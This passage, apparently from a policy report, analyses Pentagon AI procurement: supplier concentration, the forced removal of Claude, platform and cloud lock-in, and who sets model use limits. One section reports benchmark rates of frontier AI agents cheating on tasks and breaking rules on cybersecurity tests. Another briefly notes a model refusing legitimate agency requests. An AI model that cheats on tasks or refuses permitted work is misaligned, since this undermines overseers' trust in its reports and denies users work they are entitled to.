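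The distance between rivals matters as well as their number. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models races between states. In the model, a hostile competitor just behind the leader has the strongest reason to cut corners, so shared risk can fall when it catches up. Similarly, in the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind chose unsafe development more often.

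In all these models, the rivals are the firms racing to build the technology, and the Pentagon's choice of suppliers hardly changes how many there are. If it bought from one frontier developer instead of three, the other two would keep competing for business and consumer customers, who provide most of their income. Having fewer military suppliers would therefore do little to slow the race unless some developers gave up frontier AI altogether.

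### What a careless seller has to lose

A model of a race to be first is of little help in understanding a firm that sells an established product and decides each year how well to protect it. Buyers often can't tell how well the product is protected. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) that such a seller keeps up its quality only if it expects to earn more from repeat business than it would gain by cutting quality.

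Suppose a supplier can save $5 million a year by neglecting security. The buyer has a 20% chance of finding out, and if it does, the supplier loses some of its profit for ten years. The figures in the table are invented.

| Market | Yearly profit | Share of profit lost if the buyer finds out | Expected loss from a year of neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many rivals | $1 million | 100% | $2 million |
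| A few rivals | $10 million | 50% | $10 million |
| One protected seller | $20 million | 5% | $2 million |

Firms with a few rivals have the strongest reason to invest in safety and security, because only they have both a good income and a real chance of losing it. A firm with many rivals has little profit to lose, and a protected seller's buyer can't leave, so both gain from neglect. The best number of firms depends on the figures, but a single seller will probably underinvest unless somebody inspects it closely.

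### Airlines and nuclear plants

Evidence from airlines links lower profits to more accidents. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose compared the finances of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their later accidents, allowing for differences such as flying experience. An operating margin five percentage points higher was associated with an accident rate roughly 5% lower the following year. The link was strongest among smaller airlines and weak among the biggest.

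Airline deregulation only partly supports the worry that crowded markets weaken safety. Congress ended federal control of airline fares and routes in 1978, competition increased, and the accident rate kept falling. But the Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate safety, and an airline that crashes loses passengers. Regulation and the threat of losing customers work less well for a software supplier whose customer may never learn of a theft.

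In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman tested whether US nuclear reactors became less safe after utilities with regulated prices sold them to independent power companies, which critics expected to save money on safety. The utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors, mostly between 1999 and 2007, as many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Hausman compared sold and unsold reactors before and after the sales, using measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' radiation exposure. Safety did not get worse at the sold plants, and on some measures it improved.

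This is probably because a nuclear fault is expensive for an owner that depends on market sales. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $50 per megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million in revenue for each day it stands idle. A regulated utility could often pass such costs on to customers. The plant sales changed the owners' incentives more than they changed the number of competitors, and a few large companies bought many of the plants, so Hausman's results can't show whether concentration improves safety. They do suggest that firms under commercial pressure look after safety when a failure stops their income and inspectors are on site.

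### Rocket launches for the military

The government once gave up competition partly for reliability. Boeing's Delta IV and Lockheed Martin's Atlas V competed for Air Force launches, but the commercial satellite market that both had counted on collapsed. In 2005 the companies proposed to combine their government launch businesses in a joint company, United Launch Alliance (ULA), and predicted savings of $100 million to $150 million a year. The Federal Trade Commission expected the deal to harm competition, but the Pentagon said the benefits to national security, including more reliable access to space, outweighed the harm. The commission let the merger proceed in 2006 with conditions.

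ULA has since launched more than 150 rockets without destroying a payload. A rocket that failed 2% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing this, so the record is a real achievement. Its close calls include a 2007 Atlas V launch that left a pair of intelligence satellites in too low an orbit, and a 2024 launch in which the new Vulcan rocket lost part of a booster but still reached its target orbit.

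It is less clear that the merger caused ULA's good launch record. The two rockets had already flown about 15 times as competitors, with only one serious shortfall, on a test flight of the largest Delta. ULA kept both designs and many of the same engineers. The Air Force, which had lost several expensive satellites in the late 1990s, was also paying ULA close to $1 billion a year to keep its staff and launch pads ready, whether or not it launched anything. The Air Force could have paid two competing firms to do the same, though at a higher total cost.

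The government paid heavily for the arrangement. At a Senate hearing in March 2014, two rival executives with a commercial interest in the answer gave different figures for the average cost of a ULA launch. SpaceX's Elon Musk put it at $380 million, including the yearly payment, and offered to launch for about $90 million. ULA's chief executive, Michael Gass, put it at $225 million.

SpaceX first had to win certification for its Falcon 9. It signed an agreement with the Air Force on the process in June 2013 and had flown the three required missions by January 2014. The Air Force aimed to finish by December 2014 but did not certify the rocket until May 2015, after spending about $60 million. An outside review led by the retired general Larry Welch found that the Air Force had treated certification as a detailed review of the rocket's design, which was more than it needed. In December 2013,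 while SpaceX was still seeking certification, the Air Force had ordered 36 rocket cores from ULA without competition. That order mattered more than the five-month overrun because it committed much of the market to ULA.

A month after certification, a Falcon 9 broke apart while carrying cargo to the International Space Station. Another exploded on the launch pad in 2016. A long review had not prevented either accident. Neither accident destroyed a military satellite, and the Falcon 9 later flew more than 300 times in a row without a failure. A secret satellite it carried in January 2018 was reportedly lost, but press reports blamed an adapter supplied by Northrop Grumman.

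Launch prices fell after SpaceX entered the market. In 2016 SpaceX won its first competition, a contract to launch a GPS satellite for $82.7 million, about 40% below the government's estimate. ULA did not bid, but it told Reuters the following year that it had cut the price of an Atlas V by about a third. In April 2025 the Space Force divided 54 of its most demanding missions among three companies.

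| Company | Missions | Value | Average per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 28 | $5.9 billion | $211 million |
| ULA | 19 | $5.4 billion | $284 million |
| Blue Origin | 7 | $2.4 billion | $343 million |

The missions differ, so the averages are a rough comparison. ULA's is only slightly lower than the one Gass gave in 2014, after inflation.

Having another supplier also made access to space more reliable. ULA had a perfect launch record, but its Vulcan rocket arrived years late, so in 2024 the Space Force moved a GPS satellite from Vulcan to a Falcon 9, which launched it that December. Similarly, Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 had put the supply of Russian-made engines for ULA's Atlas V in doubt.

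### Microsoft's security record

Even a sole supplier has a reason to prevent launch failures, because they are public and spectacular, but security failures can stay hidden for months. The Pentagon and most of the government depend on Microsoft for email and office software. In 2021 the research firm Omdia, in a study for a trade group whose members include Google, estimated that Microsoft had an 85% share of the government's productivity software.

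In May 2023 hackers linked to China began reading the email of senior US officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They used a stolen signing key, a secret code that let them forge proof of identity, to enter the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department discovered the theft and told Microsoft. It detected the theft partly because it had paid extra for detailed activity logs that customers on cheaper plans did not get.

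In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". The hackers used a key that Microsoft had made in 2016 and should have retired in 2021, but Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys after a replacement caused an outage. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key. The board also found that Google, Amazon and Oracle had safeguards against this kind of theft that Microsoft lacked. It could make this comparison only because Microsoft had rivals.

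Since then, Microsoft has given more customers the logs for free, tied part of its executives' pay to security, and moved its signing keys into more secure hardware. By September 2024 it counted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on its security program.

Microsoft's security problems have continued. In July 2025 attackers, some linked to China, broke into about 400 organizations through flaws in its SharePoint document-sharing software that an initial patch had failed to fix. The National Nuclear Security Administration was among the victims. The same month, ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (2025) revealed that engineers in China had helped maintain Pentagon cloud systems, supervised by American escorts who often lacked the skill to check their work. Microsoft ended the practice within days.

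The case fits the protected seller in the table fairly well. The government did not switch away from Microsoft, and within weeks of the board's report two senators were objecting to a Pentagon plan to buy more of the company's security products. But Microsoft is also a bigger target than its smaller competitors, so having more breaches doesn't prove that it puts less effort into security. The comparison with other cloud companies is better evidence, because they face many of the same attackers. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so nobody has repeated the review.

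### When one flaw reaches every user

A mistake by a dominant supplier can harm many customers at once, just as a break-in can. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of a serious flaw in a year, and the military divides its work equally among its suppliers.

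| Outcome | One supplier | Three unrelated suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supplier has a flaw | 5% | 14% |
| Every user is affected at once | 5% | 0.01% |
| Average share of users affected | 5% | 5% |

With more suppliers, at least one is more likely to fail, but all of them are much less likely to fail at once. Which kind of failure is worse depends on the threat. A thief who wants a frontier model needs to break into only one developer, so theft gets easier as more developers have comparable models. During a war, losing every planning tool at once would be worse than losing a third of them at each of three different times.

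The 0.01% applies only if the suppliers share nothing. If all three run in the same cloud, and that cloud has a 2% chance of a serious flaw, the chance of a total failure is at least 2%. Larkfield and ten competitors that rent space from one integrator would fail together in the same way. The Pentagon could therefore have many suppliers and still be poorly protected from a shared fault.

### Does it matter more which suppliers?

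Frontier developers already differ a great deal in how often their AI agents cheat on tasks. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan (2026) published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures this across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Grok 4.7, from SpaceX's xAI, in 50.9%.

OpenAI, Google and xAI supply the Pentagon's general models. The table averages their rates for different lists of suppliers, assuming equal use of each.

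| Suppliers | Average cheating rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google and xAI | 20% |
| OpenAI and Google | 4% |
| OpenAI and xAI | 26% |
| Google and xAI | 29% |
| All three plus Anthropic | 16% |

Dropping one supplier could cut the cheating rate by four-fifths or raise it by almost half, depending on which one. Adding Anthropic, which the Pentagon excluded, would lower it. The choice of supplier matters more here than the number of suppliers, and the choice of model can matter as much. Google's cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, nearly eight times the rate of Gemini 4 Neon, so buying from a careful company doesn't guarantee a low rate.

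These tests use only twenty-five scenarios from one company, which can't represent military work, and the Pentagon may use older or modified versions of the models. Developers could also train their models to do well on a public test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has separately measured cheating, which it defines as any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the scope of a task. It used another AI model to review the runs and treats its results as lower bounds. All the frontier models it tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Choosing a good supplier therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

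### Can a few firms agree on safety?

An agreement to show restraint should be easier to keep with fewer firms. In the textbook case, n firms share the gains from restraint equally, and a firm that cheats takes all the gains for a year before the agreement collapses. Keeping the agreement is at least as profitable as cheating if each firm values next year's profit at no less than 1 − 1/n of this year's. This threshold is 50% for two firms, 67% for three and 92% for twelve.

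Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that firms also cooperate more readily when they trust one another and when winning is not worth vastly more than losing. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did, and to start assisting that project.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Each company promised internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up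 the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Gan expects the accord not to slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, making every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. The risk would fall further if the labs did not respond by racing harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on how well voluntary measures work over time.

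Having few firms makes a safety agreement easier to reach, but it is also the standard condition for a price-fixing cartel. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

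US law already lets competitors set some joint standards, which courts judge by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Shared testing methods should pass fairly easily. An agreement to delay the release of better models is harder to defend, because customers get less than they would without it. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. According to Fudenberg and Koh, critics also object that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the leading firms.

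The Pentagon can avoid much of this difficulty by setting the rule itself. Each supplier that accepts the security clause is making an agreement with the Pentagon, not with the other suppliers, and the clause can bind twelve firms as easily as three.

### One Western project

The extreme case is a single project to build advanced AI for the United States and its allies, which Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) discusses. One project would end most racing among Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete, and regulation could also slow separate companies. It would also end useful rivalry, in which companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

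The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution, but China might respond by pooling its own. Political leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it hard to slow down.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection, but it would also be a more tempting target. If each developer has a 5% chance of a theft in a year, as assumed earlier, three separate developers have a 14% chance of at least one. A single project is therefore safer only if its own chance stays below 14%, which is almost three times as high as 5%. A rival government might well try that much harder to break in.

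Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose misconduct, and it would be easier to make the AI secretly loyal to one person or group. A charter could require checks and balances, but the project could later drop them without losing customers to a competitor. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would do more harm than good, but stresses how uncertain this is. Losing expert outsiders would matter to the Pentagon even if more than one developer remained, because the people best able to spot a fault in one developer's model often work for another.

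## How hard is it for the military to change AI suppliers?

The fear of losing the Pentagon's business gives a supplier a reason to be careful only if the Pentagon can switch to another. In 2026 the Pentagon replaced its main AI model within about seven months, after its leaders ordered the change. Replacing the software platform or cloud that a model runs on would probably be much harder.

### What holds a buyer in place

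A buyer is locked in when it would prefer another supplier but switching would cost too much. Suppose the Air Force has used Larkfield's maintenance tool at twenty bases for several years, and a rival now offers an equally good one for less. The Air Force is locked in if switching would cost more than the lower price would save.

The Air Force would first have to move its data. Mechanics have added years of notes to the records in Larkfield's tool, and Larkfield's engineers have connected the tool to the system that orders spare parts. The rival would have to convert the notes and rebuild the connection. Larkfield also owns the software, so the Air Force can't simply hire another company to run or improve it.

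Staff habits also make switching harder. The mechanics know that the current tool raises too many alarms about hydraulic pumps and misses some wiring faults, and they would have to learn a new tool's weaknesses. The license may also require the Air Force to pay for leaving early or for running the software in another company's cloud.

The government's security approval process also makes switching harder. Larkfield already has an authorization to operate on the Air Force network, and the rival needs one before any mechanic can use its tool.

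Suppose a rival supplier's tool would save the Air Force $300,000 a year, and the Air Force expects to need such a tool for four more years. Converting data and retraining staff would cost $400,000, and approval would cost another $400,000 in documents, testing and staff time. In this invented example, approval would halve the net savings from switching, from $800,000 to $400,000.

| Approval for the rival | Savings over four years | Cost of switching | Net gain |
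|---|---|---|---|
| Not required | $1.2 million | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| Takes 12 months | $900,000 | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| Takes 18 months | $750,000 | $800,000 | −$50,000 |

The approval delay matters as well as the paperwork, because the Air Force keeps paying Larkfield's higher price while it waits. If approval took 12 months, Larkfield could charge up to about $267,000 a year more than its rival before the Air Force had a reason to switch. Without approval rules, the limit would be $100,000 a year.

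Cheaper rivals without authorization would not change these figures, so the supplier already on the network might face almost no competition even if a dozen firms make similar tools. A rival that already had authorization would be a much stronger threat, because the Air Force could switch to it without the extra cost or the wait.

### Removing Claude

The largest test so far is the removal of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic received the Pentagon's approvals for classified use in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Claude sat on top of existing software and had no direct connection to weapons.

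That should have made Claude fairly easy to remove, but the military had come to depend on it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later described a "whoa moment" when defense leaders realized how much they stood to lose (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*).

On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth excluded Anthropic over its use restrictions and gave it six months to transfer its services to another provider (Bloomberg, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). An appeals court upheld the exclusion in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

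The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, turned the decision into a formal order on 6 March. CBS News reported that commanders had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. Contractors had to stop using them on Pentagon work within the same period. If Larkfield had built its tool on Claude, it would have had to switch models, retest its predictions and perhaps reopen its authorization to operate, probably at its own expense.

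Only Davies could grant exemptions. She reserved them for "rare and extraordinary circumstances" in work critical to national security, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). On 2 April she issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180-day period. Breaking Defense reported that the deadline moved from 27 August under Hegseth's order to 2 September and then to 29 September.

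Early signs suggested that changing suppliers would be difficult. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Two days later Air Force Times (2026) carried a Reuters report in which staff, former officials and contractors said they were reluctant to give Claude up. People were again using Excel for some tasks that Claude had done, such as searching large sets of data. Developers expected to lose the AI agents they had built to sift through data.

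Some staff deliberately delayed complying. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to drag out the change, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. This was reasonable, because if the agency had switched promptly and a settlement followed, it would have had to pay to move away from Claude and then back.

Joe Saunders, head of the security contractor RunSafe Security, gave the longest forecast, telling Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. At that pace, the Pentagon would have finished between March and September 2027.

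Several suppliers were eager to replace Anthropic. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the exclusion, and small AI companies began getting calls from generals and investors, according to Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*. But in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

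Unclassified work had delays too. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but it arrived about two months late.

On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move on classified systems was complete. Vincent reported that Michael expected to finish by the end of the month, and that all the work on Palantir's Maven had moved "months ago". Michael did not explain whether the 90% was a share of systems, users or tasks. The last 10% could include the most difficult systems, since offices tend to move the easy ones first.

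### Why was it faster than people expected?

Michael gave his figure 195 days after Hegseth's order, well short of the 12 months in Saunders's lower estimate. Saunders was describing how long it takes to replace a whole system, whereas much of the Pentagon's work was putting a new model into a system it had already approved. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models and installing new ones is simple. Most of the work is in changing the software and habits that people have built around the old model.

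Maven used prompts and automated sequences of tasks that Palantir had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software. But one company controlled that software, knew how it worked and had Maven contracts potentially worth more than $1 billion to protect. Elsewhere, many separate offices and contractors had to find and replace their own uses of Claude.

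The order from the top also helped. An ordinary office that wanted a cheaper model could not expect the defense secretary to help it through the approval process, so seven months is a poor guide to how long a routine change would take. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have explained whether it shortened any security tests to meet the deadline, so some of the speed may have come from accepting more risk.

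The experience should still make model developers take the Pentagon's threat to leave more seriously, since before 2026 they might have assumed that the military would need years to remove a model from classified work. But the threat depends on the Pentagon having replacements. Michael said in May that integrating AI into classified systems takes far more work than putting it on a public cloud, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026).

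### Is the replacement good enough?

In the latest direct account, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on CBS on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. People who build AI applications choose among them.

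Two weeks later Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude, and that the military was reportedly struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. The press reports they cited for that struggle are from March, only weeks after the order, so they are weak evidence of the situation in October. Their doubt about the replacement is harder to dismiss, because nobody has published a comparison of the new models with Claude on military tasks.

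Michael and Sankar both had reasons to present the change as a success. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar says the freedom to switch models has driven Palantir's commercial growth. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. He gave no figures, and newer models might well beat the older version of Claude that those users had known.

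One anonymous official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But this comparison is between two services as well as two models. The official's complaints were about GenAI.mil, which at the time couldn't build agents or work inside an email inbox. Claude would probably have lost much of its advantage on the same restricted service.

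A replacement can also be riskier for a while even if it is just as accurate. Kahn worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, because staff would look for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. If both models are wrong 4% of the time, and staff catch 80% of Claude's errors but at first only half of the new model's, the share of answers with an uncaught error rises from 0.8% to 2%. The new model would have to be wrong only 1.6% of the time to be as safe in practice as Claude was.

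As of early December 2026, the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a final count of the systems it moved or the exemptions it granted. It has probably removed Claude from nearly all of its classified work, but it is much less certain whether that work is now better or worse.

### Palantir kept its place

The Pentagon changed the model inside Maven but kept the platform. In March, while offices were working out how to remove Claude, the department moved to make Maven a permanent program, which makes it easier to adopt across the military, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026).

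Taxpayers paid for Maven's development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies, as Toh and Mullins point out. The platform combines data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web with tools that turn it into suggested targets. The Pentagon could hire another company to build something similar, but could not give that company Maven's code without Palantir's agreement.

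The Pentagon would lose much of what makes its records in Maven useful if it switched platforms, even if it owns every record. Palantir and its users have linked the records to one another, written rules for who may see them and built the workflows that analysts follow. A new platform would need its own version of all this, new connections to each data source and a new authorization to operate. Thousands of users would have to learn it, perhaps during a war.

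New York's police department had this kind of trouble in 2017, when it was replacing Palantir's software with its own system. BuzzFeed News reported that the department could not get the analysis it had produced with Palantir in a format the new system could read. A police department can run two systems side by side for a year without much danger, but this is harder for the military in the middle of a campaign, when two headquarters might be working from different lists of targets.

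Palantir also gains from competition among model developers. If OpenAI, Google and xAI all want to supply the model inside Maven, they have a reason to cut prices and improve quality, which makes Maven more attractive without weakening Palantir's control of it. Using several developers' models through Maven makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one developer but more dependent on Palantir.

The number of model developers is a misleading measure of how freely the Pentagon can choose, because it could have six approved developers and still depend on only one supplier for software that all of them need.

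### Clouds and software licenses

Cloud services create a similar tie. The Pentagon can choose among four large providers when it starts a new project, but a system built for one may not run on another. Toh and Mullins cite the Navy, which could not move its custom cloud off Microsoft's Azure without rebuilding it, as The Register reported in September 2025.

Customers become tied to a cloud supplier gradually. A customer that only rents computing power from Azure can move fairly easily, because every large provider sells much the same thing. But engineers save months of work by also using Microsoft's own databases, login controls and monitoring tools. Amazon and Google sell equivalents that work differently, so moving later means rewriting the software and testing its security again.

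The approval system encourages teams to rely on one provider's tools. An application that uses a provider's approved security tools can inherit much of their paperwork, while a team that builds its own portable version has to prove that the version is safe. The quickest way to get an authorization to operate may therefore be to use as many of one provider's tools as possible, but each of them makes it more expensive to switch later.

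Software licenses can tie a customer to one cloud provider even when there is no technical obstacle to switching. A vendor might charge more for running its product in a competitor's cloud, or make the customer repurchase a license it already owns. GAO asked six civilian agencies about such terms for a 2024 report, and officials at five said the terms had raised their costs or limited their choice of cloud provider. None of the six had complete guidance on handling them. In 2023, GAO had found that the Pentagon's guidance and plans did not fully address the problem either.

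These audits show that restrictive licenses are common, but they rely mostly on officials' accounts and don't measure the total cost. Britain's competition regulator went further in July 2025, concluding that Microsoft's licensing terms made it harder for Amazon and Google to compete with Azure for customers who use Microsoft's software. The Pentagon is one of the biggest users of that software.

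A model developer can have the same advantage if it belongs to a cloud company. If Google offered Gemini at a discount to agencies that already used its cloud, an agency that switched to ChatGPT would lose the discount or have to move its data as well. OpenAI and Anthropic rely more on other companies' clouds, which makes their models easier to use on several clouds and also easier to drop.

### When the lead keeps changing

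Lock-in does more harm in a market where the best product changes quickly. A warship might not be surpassed for twenty years, so a navy that can't switch loses little in any one year. The lead in AI can change much faster. On 28 October 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis put Gemini 4 Carbon, made by the Pentagon supplier Google, first on its index of model ability. Anthropic, which the Pentagon had just finished removing as a supplier, released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it took first place.

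A buyer that takes seven months to switch models can't keep up by always switching to the best one, because the lead may have changed several times before it finishes. It does better to keep several models approved at once and move work among them. Michael gave a similar reason for calling it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model". Even without the quarrel with Anthropic, he said, that model might have fallen behind.

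A simple calculation shows how much a second or third supplier can help. Suppose each developer's newest model is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100 in a given month, independently of the others. The best of n models then scores 100n/(n + 1) on average, which is 50 with one supplier, 67 with two, 75 with three and 80 with four.

Most of the gain comes from the first few suppliers, and leaving out a fourth supplier lowers the score by five points. The loss is larger if the excluded developer is usually among the best, as Anthropic has been. Real scores differ much less than this, so the exact number of points matters less than the fact that the gains shrink with each added supplier.

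Military users don't always need a model that ranks high on a general index. Larkfield's tool might read maintenance records just as well with last year's model. A few months' delay matters far more to a team defending a network against hackers who use the newest models. Michael's remarks about Grok's speed suggest another reason to keep several suppliers, since the fastest model and the most accurate one may come from different companies.

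Approval delays limit how much the military gains from having more suppliers. If developers release a better model every three months and the military takes six months to approve each one, its users will always be about two versions behind, whichever company they choose.

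## Who decides how a military AI model behaves, the buyer or the supplier?

The Pentagon dropped Claude because Anthropic would not give up two use restrictions; it had no complaint about the model's performance. Whether a supplier can keep such limits normally depends on how good the Pentagon's alternatives are and how much the supplier needs the sale. In 2026 it also came to depend on how severely the government could punish a refusal.

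### What each side loses by walking away

Suppose a model is worth 100 to the Pentagon without the supplier's limits and 80 with them. If the next best unrestricted model is worth 50, the Pentagon accepts the limits. If that alternative is worth 90, the Pentagon switches to it. The limits reduce the model's value by 20 in both cases, and the Pentagon's decision changes only because the alternative is better.

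The Pentagon is more likely to find a good alternative when there are more suppliers. Suppose each rival's model is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the Pentagon, independently of the others. The Pentagon leaves its current supplier if the best rival model is worth more than 80, or more than 90 if switching costs it 10.

| Rivals selling without limits | Chance the Pentagon leaves if switching is free | Chance it leaves if switching costs 10 |
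|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 36% | 19% |
| 3 | 49% | 27% |
| 5 | 67% | 41% |

Competition weakens a developer's limits only if some competitors don't impose them. If every developer insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would gain nothing by switching, however many developers there were. A developer that wants its limits to hold therefore needs its competitors to insist on them too, but it risks an antitrust suit if it makes an agreement with them to do so.

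The supplier also compares the deal with walking away. Anthropic's July 2025 award was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. That was a little over 2% of its 2025 revenue, which was below $4.9 billion by Epoch AI's figures. At a 25% profit margin, losing the award would cost Anthropic about $25 million a year in profit. It could easily lose more than that if dropping the limits made researchers quit or put off other customers.

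### Where a limit can sit

A developer can restrict a model through its training, software that monitors its use, or the contract. Claude Gov, the military version of Claude, had all three kinds of restriction, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

| Place | How the limit works | On Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
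| Training | The developer teaches the model to refuse some requests | The Pentagon and the cloud host test each new model before approving it |
| Automatic safeguards | Software scans requests and may block some | The software records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't block anything |
| Contract | The customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes | Anthropic can't see how the military uses the model or stop a forbidden use |

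Anthropic can't change a model or shut it down after delivery, according to evidence that the government did not rebut. A contract limit therefore works only if the Pentagon follows it or an insider reports a violation.

A trained refusal takes effect without anyone monitoring use, but it can block legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the fix.

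Anthropic's two limits were in the contract, but much of the Pentagon's stated fear was about training, because officials can test a model but can't find out everything it might do by reading its weights.

### The demand and the refusal

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a version of Claude for GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its use restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks a target without a human decision. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for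 AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the limits in emails to Emil Michael. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had never considered, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He said the limits reflected what Anthropic knew about its models' failures, not a judgment of the Pentagon's military expertise. Anthropic also gave a moral reason, telling the court that giving up the limits would contradict the purpose for which its founders had started the company. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

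Hegseth and Michael held that the law and elected leaders decide what the military may do, and that a supplier that adds its own limits gains a veto over operations. In a memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operational decisions. He later said that at a meeting in December its leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software contractor, had questioned Claude's use during a military operation. Michael feared that a company this uneasy about its customer might disable Claude during a war or quietly alter a later version. He also accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for publicity.

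Michael's fear of a shutdown was technically unfounded, and the government later stopped defending that claim in court. His worry about later versions is harder to dismiss, because a developer trains every new model and no test covers everything. But the same worry applies to OpenAI, Google and xAI. The executive's question is weak evidence, since the record doesn't show what it was about, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that operation.

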